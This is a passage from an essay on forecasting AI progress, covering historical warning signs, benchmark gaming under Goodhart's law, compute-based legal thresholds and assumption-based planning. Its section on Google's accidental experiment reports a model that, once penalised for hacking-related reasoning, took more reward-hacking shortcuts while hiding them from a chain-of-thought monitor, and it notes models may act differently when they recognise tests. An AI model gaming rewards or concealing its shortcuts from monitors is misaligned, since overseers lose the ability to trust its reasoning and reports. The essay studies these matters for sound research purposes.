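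On this account, smaller signs can move people gradually. A worried person can point to a model that writes code, a survey of researchers or a respected scientist who has spoken up. Grace's historical example is the ozone layer. A small group of scientists became concerned first, a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. The ozone case shows that governments can act on a danger without a single unmistakable event, though the films and anecdotes are thin evidence about how alarms usually work.

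### Reactions to AI from 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky's central prediction has held so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving among the feats that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems have since managed them all, but there is still no general agreement that AGI is near. Even researchers who follow the field closely disagree about how near a transformation is. Cotra, for example, disagrees with Kapoor's group.

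But people did react. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in August 2023. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged in a declaration signed at Bletchley Park in England that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain had set up its testing institute by then. Grace had predicted that a public figure's endorsement would work more like an alarm than a technical milestone would, and the May statement seems to have worked as one.

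The concern did not keep growing. Pew's figure was 50% in June 2025, although models had improved enormously. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in January 2025, and the next month the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration at a follow-up summit in Paris. When DeepSeek's R1 model shook markets that January, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry to compete harder. People can therefore notice the same sign and still disagree about how to respond.

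In 2026 officials responded mostly to particular dangers, which they could do without agreement about AGI. The White House ordered a classified hacking benchmark after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, and Australia planned legislation after the Medicare breach.

This record is evidence against the idea that people wait for an alarm before acting, but it is consistent with a narrower version of Yudkowsky's argument. An international agreement to slow AI development would need many rivals to believe that the danger was real and that the others believed it too. Such common knowledge matters much more for an agreement than for creating a testing institute, which a few hundred convinced people can do. None of the events since 2023 has produced it.

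### Writing expectations down

The simplest way to guard against misremembering is to write down, before the event, what would change one's mind. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other said that scores on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50–60% to 80–90%. Within months a new result reached about 70%. The forecast still held, but because it contained numbers, everyone could see how close it had come to failing.

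People can explain away a failed prediction even when they recorded it exactly. If AI does something they called impossible, they can decide that the task was easier than it looked. It helps to write down beforehand which methods would count as a shortcut, though nobody can list them all.

Recording dated probabilities also keeps forecasters from remembering their forecasts as more accurate than they were. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gave an event a 20% chance and it happened. The score is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. If the forecaster later remembers saying 40%, the score appears to be 0.36. A single score is weak evidence of skill, because events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. It takes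 dozens of forecasts to distinguish skill from luck.

Investigators also need to examine occasions when nothing happened. Barton Whaley listed 84 warnings available to Stalin before Germany invaded in 1941. The value of that number as evidence against him depends on how many similar warnings arrived in periods without an invasion. Dahl began this kind of comparison for terrorism by compiling 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and 2012, which Burkett considers especially valuable. Such lists are never complete, because agencies keep some successes secret and some plotters give up before anyone notices them.

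Heuer suggests that analysts reviewing their past judgements ask whether the opposite outcome would have surprised them. If it would not have, they did not really predict what happened.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does this record-keeping on a larger scale and collects its members' reasons along with their forecasts. In results published in late 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while members of the public expected 10%. If the figure turns out to be 40%, neither group will be able to claim that it expected it. The written reasons also show what each forecaster thought a sign meant at the time, which hindsight distorts most easily.

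The panel's longer forecasts will take years to score, and experts who read the same research may all make the same mistake. The panel can also give opinions only on the questions it is asked. If no question had covered AI agents breaking into government websites, for example, the panel would have no forecast to compare with the Medicare breach.

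## What could be observed before the major advances in AI?

Dated documents also let researchers test whether past surprises could have been foreseen, because they can read only what was available beforehand. This reduces hindsight bias but doesn't remove it, since whoever selects the documents already knows which ones mattered.

### Image recognition in 2012

The ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and counted an error when the correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. The best error rate fell from about 28% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, so extending the trend would have predicted 23% or 24% in 2012. Instead, a neural network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*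 by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. Nearly every entry used a deep neural network by 2014, but *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) reports that none did in 2010 or 2011, so earlier results could not have revealed the jump.

Early signs appeared in smaller contests. In March 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* reported that graphics chips trained large networks more than 40 times faster than ordinary processors, and predicted that the approach would work on many other visual problems. In January 2011, neural networks took the top places in the online round of a competition to recognise German traffic signs (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, *Results for IJCNN 2011 competition (1st stage)*). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues then tested people on the same images and found that the networks made fewer mistakes (*Man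 vs. Computer*).

In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber) gave evidence that the method could work on ordinary photographs as well as on traffic signs, which are designed to be easy to tell apart. It reported cutting the error on a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object from 18.5% to 11.2%. Meanwhile, ImageNet offered 1.2 million labelled training images, when most earlier collections had held tens of thousands.

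Most computer vision researchers still believed that people had to design a vision system by hand. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer, because such a network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland judged the evidence correctly. It had won eight pattern recognition contests since 2009 by Schmidhuber's own count in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), though he has a stake in who gets the credit.

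Suppose an observer in 2010 gave a 10% chance that a neural network would win ImageNet within two years. If the traffic-sign results were 2.5 times as likely if a network was going to win as if it wasn't, the estimate should have risen to 22%, with 20 months to go. If the photograph results were three times as likely, it should then have risen to 45%. These ratios are invented, but the example shows that a careful reader could have taken the possibility seriously without expecting it.

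### Go in 2016

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Less than two years earlier a journalist had asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, when a machine would beat a top player without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, in an article excerpted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014).

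Coulom's estimate fitted the evidence available to him. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote that July that the best Go program played like a very strong amateur and had beaten a top professional only with a four-stone head start. They also wrote that progress in the field had slowed. They hoped further progress would come from Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many random games from it.

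Two papers from December 2014 should have shortened the estimate. In *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, Clark and Storkey (2014) trained a network that predicted 44% of expert players' moves. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) reached 55%, compared with 35% to 39% for some of the strongest Go programs at the time. Their networks' win rate against a standard program rose from 3% for the smallest network to 97% for the largest. Both teams saw room for further improvement.

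However, the networks were not yet better than existing programs. When Maddison and colleagues added search to their network, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games, a lead of about 330 points in the Elo rating system used in chess. An established program, Pachi, beat the network alone in 89% of games at a strong setting, or about 360 points. The new approach had roughly caught up with Pachi at its first attempt. This was better evidence that Go programs were improving than of how much improvement was still needed.

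*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) identifies people who had expected superhuman Go programs soon. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was about a year too early. Early in 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, predicted it would take five years at most. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, suggested about ten years in 2007, which was nearly right, but he thought Monte Carlo techniques would not matter much, and AlphaGo combined them with neural networks. A reader commenting on *The Mystery of Go* asked whether anyone had tried a method close to AlphaGo's, neural networks with reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), but added that it would not match the best programs.

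Forecasters also had to guess how much somebody would spend on a Go program. Most Go programs came from one or two people with modest computers, but AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, and its largest version ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Brundage thought a version with a single graphics chip would have been only slightly stronger than existing programs. After the December papers, with 15 months to go, Bowling's "five years at most" was a more reasonable estimate than Coulom's ten.

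### Language models from 2018 to 2022

*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, July 2018) examined an OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling every 3.5 months. The trend soon broke. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3, which it described in May 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, whereas a 3.5-month doubling would have meant more than 400 times as much. GPT-3 was still a major advance, so the break in the compute trend was not a good reason to be less watchful.

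Trends in the models were more informative. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, released in February 2019, only to predict the next word, but it could also translate, answer questions and summarise, though badly. Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Larger versions did better, with no sign of levelling off. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws in which each tenfold increase in compute cut the model's prediction error by about 11%, and GPT-3 continued the trend four months later.

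The scaling laws did not show which skills would appear. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while a version with 13 billion got about half of the sums right. In early 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued from GPT-2's mistakes about everyday situations that researchers should invest in other approaches. How quickly such mistakes became rarer as models grew was more useful evidence than the mistakes themselves.

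None of this predicted the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI itself launched as a "research preview" in November 2022. Software developers had been able to apply for access to GPT-3 since mid-2020, but it had not become similarly popular. The best sign came ten months before the launch, when OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. A reasonable observer in 2020 could have expected much better language models within two or three years, but had little basis for predicting the year in which the public would start using them widely.

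### Reasoning and mathematics from 2024 to 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It had been open since 1946. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The main public signs had been accumulating for almost two years:

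| Date | Sign | Months before the disproof |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems reach silver-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, taking up to three days on some | 22 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 solves 74% of problems on an American olympiad qualifying exam, against 12% for GPT-4o | 20 |
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces about 25% on FrontierMath for its o3 model, where earlier models had solved under 2% | 17 |
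| July 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal level within the contest's time limit | 10 |

The result for o1 was the most informative because OpenAI explained how it was achieved. The company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to reason. DeepSeek's R1 paper then showed that a second company could get similar gains.

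Some of the evidence was misleading. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only about 10% on FrontierMath when Epoch AI tested it. That October, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Dismissing the next such announcement because of this one would have repeated the mistake Israel's leaders made in 1973, when they discounted signs of an attack after earlier false alarms.

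Forecasters had greatly underestimated the pace of progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, skilled forecasters put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3%, and subject experts put it at 8.6%. Both groups answered before reasoning models existed, so it is fairer to ask what people should have concluded in July 2025, after AI systems won gold. Olympiad problems have short solutions that somebody already knows, so winning gold is not the same as doing research. But reinforcement learning works best where a computer or an expert can check the answer, and proofs can be checked. The gold medals therefore justified a large update about AI in research mathematics and a much smaller one about AI in fields such as management consulting.

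### Hacking in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking tests into a specialised version of Epoch's capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Someone who had extended that trend would have expected a model like Mythos Preview around November 2026.

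The jump was clearest in exploitation, turning a known flaw into a working attack, and less clear in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. In curl, a heavily checked program, the model initially found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

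Several signs appeared before Mythos. No model could complete the British AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks until April 2025, a year before Mythos. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* notes that the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in its 2025 edition but described real incidents in 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* identifies a notable jump with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

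The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares the model with the earlier Opus 4.6 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

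Even after the announcement, people disagreed about what had happened. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who said it "smells overhyped". Part of the dispute came from the tests. Epoch AI found that some evaluators had used an early version of the model that was close to GPT-5.5, and that several tests were too close to saturation to distinguish the final version from GPT-5.5. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that the model fit the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed. That is compatible with Epoch AI's seven months, because a forecast based only on dates doesn't account for a sudden increase in model size.

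A security manager who read the public evidence in February could reasonably have expected AI to build working attacks within the year and started patching faster. The April results justified moving that schedule up by several months.

### When similar signs led to delay

Driverless cars had an equally promising record in 2015. No vehicle finished the American military's desert race for autonomous vehicles in 2004, but five did in 2005. In 2015 Google gave a blind man a ride on public roads in a car with no driver. Safety drivers in its Californian test cars took control 0.2 times per 1,000 miles in 2016, down from 0.8 in 2015. At that rate, takeovers would have become 100 times rarer by early 2020, or about as rare per mile as police-recorded crashes among American drivers.

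The takeover rate was still 0.18 in 2017. Ford, which had promised cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021, closed its self-driving venture in 2022. Waymo, Google's former project, opened a driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a handful of cities. The technology worked, but years later than forecast and in far fewer places. Rare situations on the road proved much harder to handle than common ones, and mistakes could be fatal.

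In the 1980s, several groups discovered how to train neural networks with multiple layers, and the method worked on a variety of tasks. But Krizhevsky and colleagues say that deep networks, which should have given the best results, proved very difficult to train, and that it took another 20 years to learn that they needed far more data and compute. In computer Go, by contrast, faster processors did little to strengthen programs from about 2000 to 2006, until a new search method could use them, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

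People who had been right about one advance could still be wrong about later ones. Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs became very good at reading particular kinds of scan, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, whose job includes much more than that.

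### Which signs recurred?

| Sign | Before the five advances | Before the four delays or disappointments |
|---|---|---|
| The same approach had succeeded on an easier task | All five | Driverless cars, 1980s networks, radiology |
| Somebody was adding much more compute, data or money | All five | Driverless cars, Go in 2000–2006, radiology |
| Results kept improving as developers added more | All five, though less clearly for hacking | Radiology only |
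| Prominent experts thought success was distant or doubted the approach | Images, Go, language models, mathematics | None clearly |
| Extending a public trend gave roughly the right date | Go, and hacking to within about seven months | None |

Success on an easier task came before nearly everything in the table, so it is weak evidence by itself. The lead time also shrank, from 20 months for the traffic-sign contest to 15 for the Go papers and for GPT-2 before GPT-3, ten for the Olympiad gold medals and two for Opus 4.6. Choosing different signs would change these intervals.

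The apparent link between expert doubt and later success is a selection effect. Surprising experts is part of what makes an advance famous, and disappointments become famous because experts promised too much.

Continued improvement with more compute, data or training best separates the advances from the disappointments. It appeared before all five advances and one of the four disappointments, a likelihood ratio of 4, but the sample is far too small to trust that figure. If this sign preceded only 55% of advances in general, it would still precede all of a random five about one time in 20. If it preceded 75% of disappointments, it would precede at most one of a random four about as often. So the true ratio could be below 1. The evidence is weaker still because the cases were not drawn at random, and because it is easier to decide whether results "kept improving" when one knows the outcome.

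A forecaster might reasonably use a likelihood ratio of 2 until someone assembles a larger set of cases and classifies the signs without knowing the outcomes. That would raise a 30% estimate to 46%, compared with 63% for a ratio of 4. A 46% chance would justify preparing for an advance but not counting on one.

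## What happens when an indicator becomes a target?

An indicator may stop distinguishing advances from disappointments when people learn that others are watching it. Investors, customers and regulators now act on AI test scores, so a developer gains from a high score whether or not its model is better.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

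The social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in 1976. According to Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". School tests, for example, measure general ability reasonably well until teachers start teaching to them. The scores then mean less, and pupils may also learn less of what isn't tested. Goodhart's law is about damage to the measure, while Campbell's also covers damage to the activity being measured.

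### Four ways a measure can fail

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified. The simplest can occur without any dishonesty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is imperfectly related to skill, so the tallest candidates will usually not be the best players.

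Suppose a company trains 27 versions of a model and enters them all on a leaderboard. The versions' true abilities average 1,200 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Each measured score also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. The best of the 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations above the mean, at 1,228. Since half of the variance in scores is error, that version's true ability is on average only about 1,214. It is about 14 points better than the average version, but its score makes the improvement look twice as large.

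The relationship between a measure and a goal can also break down when people push the measure far beyond its usual range. Among models trained on a broad mixture of text, those with higher scores on programming puzzles may also be more useful to programmers, but this is little evidence about a model trained almost entirely on puzzles. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the probability of very large gaps between the measure and the goal.

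A measure can be correlated with a goal without causing it, so changing the measure may do nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are longer because they contain more information. A system that rewards length will get longer answers, but not necessarily more informative ones.

The remaining mechanism is deliberate manipulation, in which someone works out how the measure is calculated and exploits it. Real cases often combine several mechanisms, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether someone honestly chose the best version or was trying to mislead.

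### Llama 4 and the leaderboard dispute

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores like those used to rank chess players. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

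In April 2025 Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1,417 on LMArena's leaderboard and ranked second. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta had released for download, so anyone who chose Maverick because of its ranking would have received a different model. When LMArena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on the vision leaderboard. Companies could publish their best result and keep the others private. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

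To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so the 17-point gap could be due to chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance alone.

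The paper's simulations are less convincing. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. Testing more versions cannot lower the expected best score, so the two figures can't rest on the same assumptions. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive.

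An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model. This small difference in quality could move a model up several places where many models have similar scores. LMArena is right that new votes remove the random error. In the example of 27 versions, they would bring the winner's score down from 1,228 towards 1,214.

However, new votes cannot correct for a model tuned to please voters. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a substantially better model, which is true only if voters' preferences are a good measure of quality. Singh and colleagues trained models on data mixes with different shares of arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the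 result may not carry over to human voters. The experiment is still a clear example of a score rising much faster than general ability.

### Who owned the FrontierMath problems?

The dispute over FrontierMath was about who had seen the questions. OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems and owned them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch's contract prevented it from naming OpenAI without permission, and it received that permission shortly before OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model in December 2024. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems believed only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

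Epoch said in an online discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the FrontierMath problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the agreement. Some people suspected cheating when the released o3 scored much lower in Epoch's own test than OpenAI had announced. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, or used a different selection of problems.

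By 2026 OpenAI had all 290 problems in FrontierMath's main set and the solutions to 237 of them. If a model had learned those solutions, it should do better on the 237 than on the other 53. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the 237 and 42% on the 53. But on a harder set of 48 problems, the model scored 25% on those OpenAI had seen and 55% on the rest. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

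This is reassuring, but 53 problems are too few to be conclusive. In the main set, the results are compatible with anything from a five-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the problems with known solutions. The comparison also can't detect a benefit from seeing the questions, because OpenAI had all of them. A company could hire mathematicians to solve them, or write similar problems for training, without using Epoch's answer key.

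### Google's accidental experiment

A measure can become a target without anyone intending it. Researchers often read the reasoning a model writes before its answer to look for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well.

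*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results in which words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts. It would then have taken 126 at the end, of which it mentioned 80, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Someone who monitored only the wording would have thought the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

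In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but it does show why developers should be careful about training a model on the same signs they use to monitor it. Test scores can mislead for a related reason, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use.

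### Legal thresholds based on compute

Legislators like training compute as a threshold because developers can calculate it before a model exists. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10 trillion trillion operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher.

A threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, as Nvidia did when it designed the H800 chip around American export controls. AI developers could train a large model for internal use and sell a smaller one trained on its outputs, or spend less compute on training and more on each answer. It would be hard to prove that a developer had kept a training run small to avoid regulation, because saving compute is worthwhile anyway.

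Thresholds also lose relevance even when nobody is trying to avoid them. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 10 trillion trillion operations to train in 2023 could be matched with about 0.5 trillion trillion in 2026. Training DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, took only about a third of the operations set as the European threshold. As training budgets grow, more models cross the threshold, including some that are no longer unusually capable.

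Both laws have partial remedies. The European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. SB 53 counts the compute used in later rounds of training, so a developer can't avoid the law by shifting compute to those rounds. Compute is probably best used to decide which models to examine, and tests of their abilities to determine the stricter obligations.

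### When a forecast helps to make itself true

Making an indicator a target can also keep a trend going. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. Chipmakers came to treat his prediction, known as Moore's law, as a schedule to meet.

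A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software from different companies, each of which must start work years ahead. No supplier wants to finish a costly machine before the others are ready. From the 1990s, the chip industry published roadmaps that set out what each part of the process would have to achieve, and by when. Companies could then invest on the assumption that the others would keep to the schedule, and any company that ignored it risked falling behind. Gordon Moore came to describe Moore's law as more or less self-fulfilling.

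But shared expectations could not overcome physical limits. Around 2000, Intel expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade, but heat stalled clock speeds at around 4 gigahertz a few years later. The number of components kept growing because engineers could still make them smaller.

AI has no equivalent roadmap, and rival developers keep their plans secret. But Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting models based on compute "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI". Scaling laws give companies reason to expect that a larger training run will produce a better model, which helps them raise money for the run. Chipmakers and electricity companies then expand to meet the demand they foresee, so a forecast of more compute can help bring it about.

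The effect should be much weaker for capabilities, since a company can buy chips but not a guaranteed result. But a developer might train its models on the kinds of task that a popular chart measures. The chart's trend would then continue even if progress on other work slowed.

Publicising a trend isn't enough to sustain it, even for compute. Compute stopped doubling every 3.5 months soon after OpenAI publicised that trend in 2018. Today's slower growth is easier to finance but still depends on investors. If they lost confidence, spending could fall quickly and end the compute trend. AI trend lines therefore do seem to guide investment, though less directly than the chip roadmaps did.

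### Making indicators harder to distort

Private test sets are the obvious protection against models that have seen the answers, but an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there. Singh and colleagues note that companies that connect their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every question those models receive. Strict rules on retaining such data would help, as would holding back enough problems to detect a moderate advantage. FrontierMath's 53 held-out problems were too few for this.

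Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from a leak. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month or generate them at the moment of testing. Epoch has gone further by using unsolved problems, which have no answer key to leak. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026 and required models to prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, so the test isn't yet much use for comparing weaker models. In a separate collection of open problems, Epoch retires each one once somebody solves it, because later solutions would not be new discoveries (Epoch AI, *About FrontierMath*). Keeping some old questions alongside the new ones makes it easier to compare scores over several years.

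Using several measures reduces random error. If the company with 27 versions picked the one with the highest average on four tests with independent errors, the winner's score would be about four points above its true ability instead of 14. The benefit disappears if the tests share a weakness. Four automatically scored programming tests could all reward the same narrow training, so a better combination would include work judged by people and records of how well the model performs in use.

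Audits can find faults that more data would not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, after people had cited scores on the earlier version for more than a year. Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and suggest a limit of three versions per company at a time. Readers who could see all 27 scores would know how much to discount the best one. LMArena instead promised to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. That deals with random error, but readers still can't see how many versions failed.

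Making evaluators independent of the developers they judge would address the conflict of interest behind several of these problems. It would not have prevented Google's accident, and it costs money. Writing hundreds of difficult problems is expensive, and Epoch turned to OpenAI for funding after approaching several other possible funders. Governments and charities could pay instead, with contracts that let evaluators name their sponsors and publish unwelcome results. If a developer pays, it should not own the questions or receive the solutions.

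## How can plans be tied to signposts?

An indicator can be accurate, early and hard to distort but still have no effect if nobody has decided what to do when it changes. Planners have two well-developed methods for deciding beforehand. In assumption-based planning, which comes from the American military, they identify the assumptions that could make a plan fail if they turned out to be wrong. In adaptive pathways, which comes from water management, they work backwards from the date when the next measure must be ready. AI companies mostly use a simpler method, which is to promise certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability.

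### Planning around assumptions

Dewar and three colleagues at RAND described assumption-based planning in a 1993 report for the US Army, which could no longer plan for one most likely future after the Cold War. The method has five steps:

1. List the assumptions on which the plan depends, including unstated ones.
2. Work out which of them could fail within the plan's lifetime, and how.
3. Choose signposts that would show each vulnerable assumption weakening.
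4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In Dewar's example of dinner on a restaurant patio, repairing an unreliable car beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

When asked what could change, experts tend to extend current trends. To prevent this, the RAND team asked 16 people to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and could ask ten yes-or-no questions before describing the army's job. One question was whether the United States still acted as the world's policeman. The questions showed what the experts thought might change, without requiring them to predict anything.

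Some assumptions are much easier to monitor than others. If a plan assumes that American long-range weapons will stay effective, analysts can watch for foreign demonstrations of countermeasures, and they know roughly how long armies take to turn a demonstration into a working system. But no single event would show that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the main peacekeeper, so planners would have to judge how many UN interventions would be enough to show it. Sometimes the first clear sign is the assumption's failure, as with the anti-tank weapons that caused surprise in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In such cases the report recommends hedging immediately.

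Its best example of a signpost comes from the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed stable gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European limit of 35% on the Soviet share of the market. Shell's planners thought the limit would end only if reformers took power in Moscow, so they listed possible reformers, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev made Aganbegyan his chief economic adviser.

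The story is impressive, but it comes from Peter Schwartz, who had run scenario planning at Shell, and it leaves out any signposts that misled the company. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test because people can enjoy a method that does not improve their plans.

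### Tipping points and pathways

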